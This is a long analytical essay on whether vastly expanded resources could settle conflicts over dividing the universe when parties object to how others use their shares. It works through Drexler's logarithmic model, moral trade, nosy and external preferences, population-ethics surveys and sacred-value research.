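# Opposed values and objections to how others use their resources: when abundance cannot settle the division of the universe

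## Why abundance is expected to settle disputes over resources

Most disputes over resources are about who owns how much. Some are about how an owner uses resources that everyone agrees are theirs, as when a person objects to what happens in the house next door without wanting the house. Economists treat such objections as externalities, which are effects of one party's choices on another outside any exchange between them. Moral philosophers ask whether these objections deserve any weight. Writers on the long-term future encounter them when discussing the proposal that our descendants could live with their deepest disagreements by dividing the universe, with each party following its own values in its own galaxies. The proposal suits parties who care only about their own share, but it may settle nothing for parties who also care about the other shares. A larger universe can leave some or all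 of those parties worse off.

Suppose two owners split a thousand galaxies equally. One has suffering-focused values, which put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness or other goods. The other has pro-creation values, on which creating new worthwhile lives makes the world better. The pro-creation owner fills its half with people. Most are happy, but at that scale some are almost certainly miserable. The suffering-focused owner keeps its own half empty but still objects to the misery in the other half, because it considers suffering equally bad wherever it occurs. The pro-creation owner objects to the empty half because people could have lived good lives there. If the two split ten thousand galaxies instead, the suffering-focused owner would object to ten times as much suffering.

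Some people hold roughly the first owner's outlook. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, judges that space colonization would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it, even if human values guide the process. He still advises people who share his priorities not to try to stop colonization, but to accept it and ask in return for better safeguards against the suffering it could cause. Such a bargain would address how people use galaxies without changing who owns them.

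The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with simulations. An owner might use its own machines and energy to run simulations with conscious inhabitants. A rival might object because the inhabitants suffer, or because it thinks nobody should create minds that way. Giving both of them more machines would not settle the dispute.

### Why a larger total makes sharing easier

The argument that abundance brings agreement starts with ordinary greed, and it is fairly strong for disputes that greed causes. In a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler considered a thousandfold increase in resources, the kind of increase he expects advanced AI to make possible by automating research and production. The title combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

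Two parties start with half a unit of resources each. While the total stays at one unit, whatever one gains, the other loses. If the total grows to 1.5 units and one party seizes 90 percent of it, the other is left with 0.15, far less than it started with. If the total grows to 1,000 units, the same seizure still leaves the other party better off, with 100 units, two hundred times its original holding.

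Drexler then measures gains by the logarithm of resources, a common way to express diminishing returns. On a logarithmic scale every doubling counts for the same. The written version of the argument, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives the example of a rise from $100,000 to $200,000, which has the same value on this scale as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. For a party that starts with half a unit, the model implies these gains:

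| Outcome for the party | Total grows by half | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps a half share | ln 1.5 = 0.41 | ln 1000 = 6.91 |
| It takes 90 percent | ln 2.7 = 0.99 | ln 1800 = 7.50 |
| It ends up with 10 percent | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 200 = 5.30 |

A party that can have 6.91 by sharing gets 7.50 by grabbing. The difference is 0.59 in both columns, so on a logarithmic scale the extra slice is worth as much in a big universe as in a small one. But a would-be grabber puts more at risk in the big one. Suppose a failed grab leaves it with only its original half unit. When the total has grown by half, grabbing is better on average unless it fails more than 59 percent of the time. When the total has grown a thousandfold, sharing is better once the failure rate reaches 8 percent, and if failure means a ruinous war, the tolerable risk is smaller still. Drexler argues that greed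 brings risk, and that once a party allows for the risk, trying to take everything has negative value.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes a weakness of the model in a footnote. The model's logarithm gives the same value to doubling a person's present income as to doubling an enormous windfall, but most people would care far more about the first. The essay infers that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which people view it, and its argument requires decision-makers to face the whole expansion as, in effect, a single step. If they instead faced a series of modest increments and contested each one, each increment would put them back in the left-hand column.

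The argument also depends on diminishing returns. A party with linear values, for whom twice the resources are worth twice as much without limit, gains 499.5 units from a half share and 899.5 from taking 90 percent. It should gamble on the larger share unless it thinks the chance of failure is above 44 percent. Such parties may matter most. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how a very good future might come about, argues that as people grow richer, they satisfy the wants that are quickly satisfied and spend the rest on those that are not. These remaining wants need not be noble. Someone might want galaxies as collector's items or ever more shrines to himself, or might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

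It is also unclear how soon people's private wants would be satisfied. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without depleting their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that amount. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth will not by itself shift spending toward altruism. The evidence does seem weak, because billionaires' spending is a poor guide to how people would use the resources of a galaxy.

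### Giving each party what it values most

Even parties that want a lot of resources can agree on how to divide them if they want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the total utilitarians use all the other accessible galaxies as their theory recommends. Each group then has a future that is nearly as good as possible by its own standard. The majority can give up almost all the galaxies and still achieve this because its values are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy them.

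The parties might reach this arrangement through moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better by its own moral view. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares chiefly about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty and does not think that animals matter morally. She gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, he stops eating meat, and both are pleased with the trade. Forethought expects differences of this kind to persist among technologically advanced groups. Some will especially value our own solar system while others are indifferent to location, and some will want goods soon while others can wait.

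A small calculation shows how much the parties can gain. Call one party's values mundane, meaning that they attach to life on and around Earth, and the other's exotic, as total utilitarianism is. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the exotic party and y the fraction of distant resources that goes to it. The mundane party gets the rest. Suppose their scores are

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

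U_e = x + 100y

The mundane party thus values the nearby region a hundred times as much as the distant one, and the reverse is true of the exotic party. If they split each region equally (x = y = 0.5), each scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the mundane party takes everything nearby and the exotic party everything distant (x = 0, y = 1), each scores 100, nearly double, though the total resources are unchanged. The opposite assignment would give each a score of 1.

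The hundredfold weights are illustrative, and the gain depends on them. Two total utilitarians with different theories of wellbeing would both want the distant region for their own purposes, and neither would have anything they valued little to offer the other. Forethought therefore thinks large mutual gains are especially unlikely where the prevailing values are linear and give the far future as much weight as the present.

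### What each party's score leaves out

The formulas for U_m and U_e count how much of each region a party holds. Neither they nor Drexler's logarithms include a term for what the other party does with its share. The Milky Way division works only if common-sense people do not mind what fills the other galaxies and total utilitarians do not mind what happens in this one. All three cases assume that each party cares only about its own share.

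Adding the missing term, an owner's objection to how others use their resources, changes the result of Drexler's model. Suppose an owner's rival spends its whole share on simulations that the owner detests, and each doubling of the simulations lowers the owner's score by as much as doubling its own share would raise it. The owner's score is then the logarithm of its own share minus the logarithm of the rival's. If a thousandfold expansion is split evenly, the owner scores 6.91 − 6.91 = 0. If the owner takes 90 percent, it scores 7.50 − 5.30 = 2.20, the same as if the total had not grown at all. The expansion therefore has no effect on the score. The argument from risk also fails, because a peaceful half share is now worth nothing to the owner, and apart from the damage from a war, it loses nothing by trying for more.

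Trade can still benefit both parties if one objects only mildly to how the other uses its resources. In the two-region example, suppose the mundane party loses 60 points if the exotic party uses the whole distant region, and proportionally less if it uses part. The mundane party then scores 50.5 − 30 = 20.5 under an even split and 100 − 60 = 40 under specialisation, so it still prefers to specialise. With a penalty of 120 points, the scores become −9.5 and −20, so the trade that nearly doubled both parties' scores before now leaves the mundane party worse off than an even split. The mundane party prefers to specialise only if the penalty is below 99 points.

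Drexler addresses some concerns about other people's holdings. For those who care about rank, he points out that growth can preserve relative wealth, with billionaires building starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He also thinks people object to others' wealth and security largely because the wealthy tend to use both at everyone else's expense, and he hopes purely defensive military systems could remove the danger. The essay version adds that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". But defenses that stop a rival's weapons would not change an owner's disapproval of what the rival does at home.

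The expectation that abundance helps rests on an assumption that the economists Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) call social monotonicity in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*. It holds that, whatever people have now, any additional resources can be distributed in a way that makes everyone better off. The assumption can fail, as in their example of the Hateful Society, where two identical agents each score their own satisfaction minus twice the other's. If each gets 10 units of satisfaction from its share, each scores 10 − 20 = −10. If each gets 100, each scores −100. Both would do better, scoring 0, if all the resources were left unused, but neither will leave its own share idle, because using it raises its score whatever the other does.

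The agents in that example have separable values, which means that how each ranks its own options does not depend on the other's choices. Such an agent can still be made better or worse off by what the other does, whereas the wellbeing of a party with no objections does not change when others act. The two are easy to confuse because both ignore others' choices when ranking their own options. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that people with separable preferences behave in a competitive market exactly as selfish people would, so one cannot tell from their purchases how they feel about anyone else's consumption.

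They consider hatred on that scale pathological, and social monotonicity holds in all the specific models of envy, altruism and fairness that they discuss. That is reassuring for shoppers, but less so when one party wants to create new lives and another wants to prevent them, since each extra galaxy is an opportunity to create more.

### Terms for the problem

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, as quoted in Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference "for the assignment of goods and opportunities to others". His example was a law school that excludes black applicants. A white candidate may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he holds black people in contempt, which is an external one. Chang notes that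 Dworkin never specifies what counts as a good. If the satisfaction of an external preference counts, every external preference is also a personal one, and an owner could claim that it simply enjoys a universe free of its rival's simulations. This report therefore defines an external preference as any preference about what other parties do or have, however much pleasure its holder takes in seeing it satisfied.

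External preferences can be compatible with each other. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. When one party acts on such a preference, everyone who shares it is pleased. Nosy preferences are a narrower kind that causes trouble. They concern how another party uses resources that the holder accepts as that party's own. For example, a faith has a nosy preference if it accepts that a hilltop belongs to a neighbouring faith but still wants a say in what is built there. If both faiths claimed the hilltop, they would have an ordinary dispute over ownership.

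| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External preference | A preference about what other parties do or have | An owner wants its rival to have fewer machines than it has itself |
| Nosy preference | An external preference about how another party uses resources accepted as that party's own | An owner wants its rival to stop running simulations on the rival's own machines |
| Separable values | Values under which a party's ranking of its own options does not depend on others' choices | An owner detests its rival's simulations but would use its own galaxies in the same way without them |
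| Objection ratio | How many units of its own resource use a party would give up to prevent one unit of another party's use | A suffering-focused owner would leave two of its galaxies idle to keep one of its neighbour's empty: a ratio of 2 |
| Zero-sum | Whatever one party prefers, the other disprefers to the same degree, so no change benefits both | One owner counts each new life as +1, the other counts it as −1, and neither cares about anything else |
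| Negative-sum | The parties' use of their shares leaves all of them worse off than if the resources lay unused | Two owners run simulations, and each hates the other's twice as much as it values its own |
| Disagreement point | What each party gets if no agreement is reached | Talks fail, and the pro-creation owner fills its half while the other half stays empty |
| Pareto improvement | A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off | The pro-creation owner prevents some misery in its galaxies at no cost to its own aims |
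| Linear values | Values on which twice the resources are worth twice as much, without limit | For the pro-creation owner, twice as many galaxies of worthwhile lives are twice as good |
| Satiable values | Values that a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet | An owner wants one flourishing planet free of simulations and has little use for a second |
| Suffering-focused values | Values that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods | An owner prefers an empty galaxy to one where billions thrive and some live in agony |
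| Pro-creation values | Values on which bringing new worthwhile lives into existence makes the world better | An owner prefers a galaxy of happy new people to an empty one |
| Moral trade | An exchange after which each side judges the world better by its own moral view | The suffering-focused owner cedes some galaxies, and the pro-creation owner screens out lives of agony |
| Threat | A commitment to do what another party disvalues, made in order to extract a concession | An owner announces simulations of torment unless its rival hands over a galaxy |

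Anyone judging a proposed division must first find out which external preferences the parties hold and how strong they are, because the parties' behaviour as buyers and sellers won't reveal this. They must then calculate whether any division leaves every party better off than its disagreement point. If none does, the parties can still bargain over how resources are used without changing who owns them, along the lines Tomasik suggests. Someone then has to decide which objections an owner must respect. Amartya Sen's proof, which Chang discusses, complicates that decision by showing that liberal rights can lead to outcomes everyone would prefer to avoid. The bargain also needs protection against threats and against parties who invent or exaggerate objections to win concessions. Finally, the parties need a way to check on one another and enforce the terms between galaxies that may be millions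 of light years apart.

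## Finding out what each party objects to and how strongly

Anyone judging a proposed division has to test for objections directly, because what a party buys and sells does not reveal what it thinks of its neighbours. The tester can ask the party to rank outcomes that differ only in what another party does with its resources. The sizes of both shares stay the same, as does everything the first party does with its own. Unless the first party is indifferent among these outcomes, it has at least one nosy preference, and the order of its ranking shows what it minds.

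Few parties would have as few objections as the Namuhs, an imaginary species that Oesterheld describes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper on how agents who can never meet might still cooperate. Namuhs care only about other Namuhs. They are indifferent to suffering elsewhere and to whether other civilisations flourish, so they would accept any division that gave them enough for themselves. Humans, even those with ordinary moral views, also care about how others behave. Oesterheld notes that most people who would not kill also want to prevent murders in general, and that many who avoid lying strongly dislike it when others lie.

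An assessor could find a party's objection ratio by offering it a series of exchanges. In the first, the party leaves one of its galaxies idle and its neighbour does the same. In later exchanges, the party must leave two idle for the neighbour's one, then three. If it accepts two and refuses three, its ratio lies between 2 and 3. This works only for a party that has some use for its own galaxies. A suffering-focused owner who would keep its half empty anyway gives up nothing by promising to do so, so the assessor would have to measure its objection in something else it values, such as the resources it spends on research. A party that expects its answers to affect its share also has a reason to exaggerate.

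### Five kinds of value

Suppose a rival owns a fixed stock of machines, which it can leave idle or use to run simulations, and nobody else runs simulations. The table shows how a party's satisfaction would change with the rival's choices if the party's own share stayed the same.

| What the party wants | The rival starts 1,000 simulations | The rival cuts them to 500 | The rival stops the last 500 |
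|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share for itself | No change | No change | No change |
| More than others have | No change | No change | No change |
| A particular place | No change, unless the machines stand there | No change, unless the machines stand there | No change, unless the machines stand there |
| As few simulations as possible | Falls by 1,000 | Recovers by 500 | Recovers by 500 |
| No simulations anywhere at all | Falls to its minimum | No change | Recovers completely |

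Oesterheld's Maximizer Monarchs belong in the top row. A queen who wants as many paperclips as possible and a king who wants as many staples as possible rule separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one monarch spends on the other's product is an equal loss to their own, so neither can gain from a deal, and Oesterheld calls the situation zero-sum. The queen doesn't object to staples, and she would be no happier if the king left his steel unused. She would like him to make paperclips, but to her that is equivalent to receiving his steel, so she wants a larger share. The monarchs are rivals but not nosy, and both would be better off if each had ten times as much steel.

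A party that wants to have more than others has an external preference, but only about how much the others own, not how they use it. Two such parties cannot both get their way, however large the universe, because each wants to be ahead of the other.

Places are harder to classify. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. A replica of the site in another galaxy would please neither group, so abundance does not resolve the conflict. But the test cannot begin until the groups agree on whose site it is.

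The last two rows both describe nosy preferences, but they differ in how the objection grows. An owner who wants as few simulations as possible objects twice as much to 2,000 as to 1,000, so a single objection ratio describes the preference at every scale. An owner who wants none anywhere assigns 0 to a universe without simulations and −1 to a universe with any number of them. A rival who cuts 1,000 simulations to one does nothing for this second owner, who would still give up a great deal to stop the last one. Once one simulation exists, though, a larger universe cannot make matters worse for this owner. Oesterheld's imaginary "advanced math maximizers" have a benign version of this attitude, since they want interesting theorems known but see no added value when someone elsewhere discovers the same theorem again.

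### Objections that come from fear

An owner may object to its rival's machines because it expects them to produce weapons. In principle the test excludes this worry, because it holds the owner's share fixed, but people asked about a rival's behaviour seldom imagine that their own safety is guaranteed. The assessor should therefore ask twice, adding the second time that the rival could never damage or take the owner's galaxies. If the owner still objects, the objection is intrinsic. If not, the owner wanted security, and defensive systems of the kind Drexler hopes for would provide it.

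People who want a less crowded universe may object to different things, so it helps to ask whether they would still object if they were guaranteed never to be affected. Residents often oppose new housing because they expect full parks and noisy streets, and people alive today might oppose filling the galaxy for the same sort of reason. Abundance can satisfy them, because the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, more than ten for every living person, and is a tiny part of what settlers might reach. Others would object even with that guarantee, however much space there was. Some find an untouched cosmos more beautiful than one packed with minds, however joyful. Others hold averagism, the view that the average level of wellbeing matters and the total does not, so they think a distant galaxy of modestly happy people makes the universe worse by lowering the average.

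### Which visions can live beside others

A party can object strongly to what its neighbours do and still leave them alone. Bader's *The framework for utopia* describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's classification of utopians by how they treat people who disagree with them. Existential utopians are neutral about how others live. Missionary utopians want everyone to adopt their vision, but only by free choice. Imperialistic utopians approve of forcing others to adopt their vision.

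Nozick proposed that people with opposed values could all live under a minimal state, which prevents coercion and otherwise lets people form whatever communities they like. Bader argues that this arrangement forbids imperialist behaviour but not imperialist communities, which critics have often taken it to outlaw. Imperialists can run a community on their own principles, and there may be no other community that any of them would rather join. But they would still prefer their community to be in a world where they could impose those principles or where everybody already shared them. Missionaries, too, are not fully satisfied while anyone disagrees with them.

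Bader concludes that the framework can satisfy everyone's preferences about the community they belong to, and that no larger non-arbitrary set of preferences could be satisfied for everyone at once. The same distinction separates the Namuhs from everyone with a nosy preference. It explains why a division of galaxies can give every party its ideal home and still leave some of them unhappy. Leaving their other preferences out of the definition of utopia does not make them any happier. Whether their unhappiness should count is a further moral question.

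An assessor therefore needs to know both how strongly a party objects and what it would do about it. Tomasik would rather bargain with space colonizers than try to stop them, so he is closer to a missionary than to an imperialist, though he may object as strongly as any imperialist.

### Why some object to new lives and others want them

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, describe a world of 2.5 billion people, 1 billion of them happy and 1.5 billion unhappy. Forty years later, 3 billion people are happy and 2 billion are unhappy. Classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, implies that the world has improved, since a deficit of half a billion has become a surplus of one billion. Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering and implies that the world is worse. Suppose a party takes a position between these and counts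 each unhappy life as w times as important as a happy one. The world's score changes from 1 − 1.5w to 3 − 2w, which is an improvement if w is less than 4. Two parties with weights of 3 and 5 would disagree about whether the change was good, although both care about happiness and give suffering extra weight.

Part of the case for suffering-focused values rests on the idea that nobody misses out by not being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, leaving a galaxy empty deprives no one, but a person whose life is mostly agony exists and has a complaint. Philosophers use the term "the asymmetry" for the view that adding happy lives is neutral and adding unhappy ones is bad. One can defend it by holding that coming into existence can be worse for a person than never existing, but cannot be better.

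A separate argument is that one person's happiness cannot compensate for another's suffering. In a story by Ursula Le Guin, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the perpetual misery of one child. Many readers feel that no number of happy citizens makes up for this, because the child gets nothing from their happiness. Some philosophers add that certain experiences, such as burning alive, are so bad that no amount of pleasure could outweigh them, even in the same person's life.

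People with pro-creation values doubt that the asymmetry is coherent. If the misery a child would suffer is a reason against having it, they see no reason why the joy it would feel should count for nothing. Total utilitarians say that joy counts in full, so adding anyone whose life is better than neutral improves the world. They can point out that strict negative utilitarianism ranks an empty universe above one with trillions of blissful lives and a single toothache. But many people reject a consequence of total utilitarianism that Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, which is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of perfectly happy people. A less theoretical reason for wanting more people is that a larger civilisation may produce better art and faster science, and its members can choose among more ways of life.

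In one respect, the pro-creation owner objects less strongly to a neighbour's empty galaxy than the suffering-focused owner does to a full one. The pro-creation owner counts an empty galaxy as neither good nor bad, and will usually welcome more space for everyone because some of it will be its own. The suffering-focused owner considers its neighbour's use of a galaxy worse than leaving it empty, and would prefer that the extra space did not exist.

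#### Spreading wild animal life

The two outlooks conflict over an actual proposal by some scientists and philosophers to seed other planets with life. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* opposes the idea because most sentient wild animals die young, often from hunger, thirst, parasites or injury, and a new biosphere would probably repeat the pattern. Pain helps animals survive by steering them away from danger, and the paper cites evidence that punishments generally guide behaviour better than rewards do. Life that evolved from seeded bacteria would therefore probably evolve suffering again.

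Several writers have argued that nature contains more pleasure than suffering, though some argue this only for vertebrates, which are mostly fish. The paper answers that their evidence justifies uncertainty at best, and that people disagree about how much pleasure makes up for how much suffering. It adds that a bare surplus of pleasure is too low a standard for seeding a planet, which nobody could reverse, whereas a civilisation that holds back can change its mind later. Others hold that life or ecosystems have value in themselves, so a living galaxy might be better than a dead one even if its inhabitants suffered more than they enjoyed. The paper replies that there is something presumptuous in deciding that an animal ought to live for the sake of a value unrelated to how its life feels.

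A common retort is that anyone who thinks this way should want to exterminate the wild animals on Earth. The paper answers with the analogy that one can condemn conceiving a child whom one intends to abandon without wanting to kill orphans. This distinction is useful to an assessor because a party that objects to creating new beings may not want to remove existing ones, and its objection may no longer apply once they exist.

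#### Disagreement about facts

Two parties may also oppose the same project for different reasons. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes a person's N-ratio, how much good they think it takes to make up for each unit of bad, from their E-ratio, how much bad they expect for each unit of good. A person thinks the future is worth having if the product of the two is below 1. Someone who demands three units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and expects one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness, gets 0.3 and is in favour. A second person who also demands three but expects one unit of suffering for every two of happiness gets 1.5 and is against. A third who shares the first person's forecast but demands fifteen units of happiness for each unit of suffering also gets 1.5 and is against. Better evidence, or a promise to screen out bad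 lives, could win over the second person, but the third would have to expect less than one unit of suffering for every fifteen of happiness before agreeing.

### How heavily people weigh suffering

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, they asked Americans recruited online to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy all the time, with a feeling like falling in love, and the rest were extremely unhappy, with a feeling like torture. One group said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. A second group answered the same question about the proportion of happy time in each person's life. Among the 474 people who passed attention checks, the average answer in both groups was about 75 percent.

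Torture may have struck people as more intense than falling in love. The researchers therefore gave 356 other people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with −1 and +1 for feelings barely distinguishable from neutral. The last column below shows the calculated percentage at which happiness and suffering would cancel out if participants took the scale literally, with extreme as 100 and mild as 1, and gave happiness and suffering equal weight.

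| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average percentage of happy people required | Percentage with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72 | 50 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65 | 50 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82 | 99 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62 | 1 |

The first two rows support the idea that people give suffering extra weight, and more so when feelings are extreme. The other two suggest that participants were not adding up units of feeling. On the literal scale, one person in perfect bliss would balance a hundred people in very slight discomfort, yet participants still wanted a clear majority to be blissful. An answer of 75 percent is therefore evidence that people lean towards giving suffering extra weight, but it is a poor measure of how much happiness they think would outweigh a given amount of suffering.

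The wording of the question also greatly affects the answers. When participants had to say how many times more numerous the happy people should be, instead of giving a percentage, the median answer was 8.5, against 3 or 4 with the original wording. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which advocates that priority, cites a pilot study of 172 people by the same researchers. Participants said at what ratio they would push a button to create a new world, and the average was about 100 to 1. People seem to be much more cautious about causing suffering than about judging a world that already contains it.

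These differences determine whether a person objects to a neighbour's galaxy. Suppose that 95 percent of its inhabitants are very happy and 5 percent are miserable. If each miserable inhabitant counts 3 times as much as each happy one, the score is 95 − 15 = 80, and the respondent should be glad that the galaxy exists. If each counts 100 times as much, the score is 95 − 500 = −405, and the respondent should object. An assessor might therefore class the same person as content or as strongly opposed, depending on which question the assessor asked.

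A minority appear to hold that no ratio of happiness to suffering is enough. In a survey of 99 people that the Center for Reducing Suffering also cites, about 45 percent said that no number of happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering. The sample was small, and the question was about their own lives. In a 2017 survey of 14,866 people, about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" as the most important aim for a future civilisation, but the ranking does not show what they would give up for it.

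The idea that creating happy people is neutral has less support. Caviola and colleagues found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also describe a study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 percent of participants considered both the child's possible suffering and its possible happiness morally relevant, and only 15 percent held the strict asymmetry, on which only the suffering matters. In another of Spears's studies, 46 percent thought a larger population was better than a smaller one when the lives were excellent, and 35 percent thought so when the lives were good. When the lives were bad, 69 percent preferred the smaller population.

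Most people in these samples, then, are neither strict negative utilitarians nor indifferent to new happy lives. It is unclear how much of this would survive careful thought. Participants judged it an improvement to add suffering people to an even more miserable world, because the newcomers raised the average. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total grew stronger. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, argues that the average respondent's views are inconsistent and that philosophers would find some of them implausible. Caviola and colleagues also cite a study in which people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. An assessor needs to know whether someone who calls a rival's simulations intolerable would consider a million times as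 many to be a million times worse, but that person may not have thought about it.

### Attitudes to creating sentient AI

The closest thing to a survey about other people's simulations is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which the Sentience Institute has run in the United States since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from November and December 2024 for two groups. One was 1,099 adults from a panel that matches the population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other was 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website many researchers use to recruit participants. A ban on developing sentient AI was supported by 66 percent of the representative group and 57 percent of the Prolific group. In earlier representative samples, support was 58 percent in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023. All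 these percentages exclude people who had no opinion.

The question did not separate objections from fear, so the two-thirds majority for a ban is not clear evidence of a widespread nosy preference. A respondent might want the ban because sentient machines could suffer, or because they could be dangerous. Some evidence supports each motive. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that moral concern for AI rose between the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, which had 3,500 participants in total. The institute's *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that people's trust in AI, its makers and the government, together with the risks they perceive, predicts their support for strong measures such as this ban. The Prolific sample was lower on moral concern, perceived risk and support for the ban, so comparing the two groups cannot show which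 motive led people to support the ban.

Many respondents were also unsure what they were judging. In the representative sample, 17 percent believed that sentient AI already existed, 38 percent were not sure, and 48 percent reported no experience with robots or AI. The institute ran the survey again in 2025, and opinions may have changed since these people answered. For dividing a universe, it would be more useful to have respondents suppose that the machines could never threaten anyone outside their own galaxy, and then offer respondents something in exchange for allowing the machines.

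### When payment hardens an objection

Offering a party something in exchange assumes that it is willing to trade. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested that assumption with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question, but some refused any trade, however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists and said that they held the issue as a sacred value. Of the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up land. So were 54 percent of the students about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and around 80 percent of the refugees about that right.

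Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned hypothetical peace deals. The first contained only the compromise. In one experiment with settlers, for example, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, and there would be two states. The second added a material benefit, here a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third replaced the money with a symbolic concession by the other side. The Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them, although Israel would not have had to absorb any refugees under the basic deal either.

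When the deal came with a payment, participants who did not regard the issue as sacred showed less anger and less support for violent opposition, as an economist would expect. Moral absolutists showed more outrage and more support for violence. The symbolic concession, by contrast, cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter of what they were under the basic deal, and roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal among absolutist students. It did so without making participants any more confident that the deal would work. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, says in an article published by the Library of Social Science (2018) that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

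This is a serious problem for an assessor who raises the offer one galaxy at a time. An absolutist may refuse each higher offer more firmly, and the assessor may conclude that the objection ratio is infinite, though the response to the symbolic concessions suggests otherwise. Ginges and colleagues point out that people do trade one sacred value against another, so a party that refuses may be objecting to what it was offered. It makes sense to ask first whether a party would consider any trade and, if it says no, what it would want its opponent to give up. Earlier laboratory researchers had concluded that people abandon supposedly sacred values when keeping them requires a large enough sacrifice. The deals in this study were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by refusing a billion dollars.

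All of this evidence comes from humans. An agent with other origins might have no sense of insult and no special horror of suffering. Oesterheld observes that people can program an AI to pursue any goal, so the Maximizer Monarchs could exist, and a survey of Americans would not predict how the queen responds to an offer of steel. Other evolved species are perhaps a little easier to guess about. If natural selection favours pain as a guide to behaviour, they may be familiar with suffering and weigh it heavily, but that is speculation. The assessor would have to learn any non-human party's goals from its design or conduct, and then apply the test to it directly.

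### How common irreconcilable values are

A proposal to give nearby resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values led to an argument about how often such objections occur. A critic said some people's utopias are mutually net negative, meaning each is worse than nothing by the other's standard. One person may see the natural world as a pit of suffering, while another sees life in a fully AI-managed environment as a kind of torture for everyone in it. The critic saw no compromise between them and called this the real difficulty in splitting up the universe.

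The proposal's author replied that the plan depends on the values humans actually hold and was never meant to work for every conceivable set. The author argued that people who see nature as a mass of suffering tend to care about quantity and the long term, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The author admitted to having no good answer for someone who cares only about whether any suffering exists on Earth, but thought such people were rare and disputes over sacred sites more common. The critic was not persuaded, and objected that somebody loses badly in any future because there are people like Tomasik and also people who think nature has intrinsic value. The author gives a probability of only 45 percent to the premise that the values will remain compatible.

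The reply works for Earth but makes the problem worse elsewhere. Suffering-focused people may well let others keep forests and predators on one planet because they care much more about the distant galaxies, which hold nearly all the resources. But total utilitarians want those galaxies for the same reason. A party that objects in proportion to quantity will object most strongly to the other side's largest plans.

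It is also hard to judge how rare these conflicts are by counting people. Surveys suggest that few people are strict negative utilitarians, but the universe would be divided among parties that control resources, and one strong objector among them is enough to leave somebody unsatisfied. Oesterheld expects zero-sum conflicts to be rare because most resources suit one goal better than another and because many goals are compatible. The first reason helps rivals such as the king and queen, who could trade if one of them had better ore for staples. It helps little when an owner objects to the use itself, wherever it takes place. The second reason is more promising. Oesterheld gives the example of a society whose citizens are both happy and virtuous, and a galaxy might likewise be full of new people and almost free of agony.

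## Calculating whether any division leaves every party better off

An assessor who knows how strongly each party objects to the others' use of resources can check with simple algebra whether any division would leave every party better off than an empty universe. The model here is only illustrative, and assumes that all galaxies are equally useful, that each party uses its whole share, and that a party objects as much to the thousandth galaxy its rival uses as to the first.

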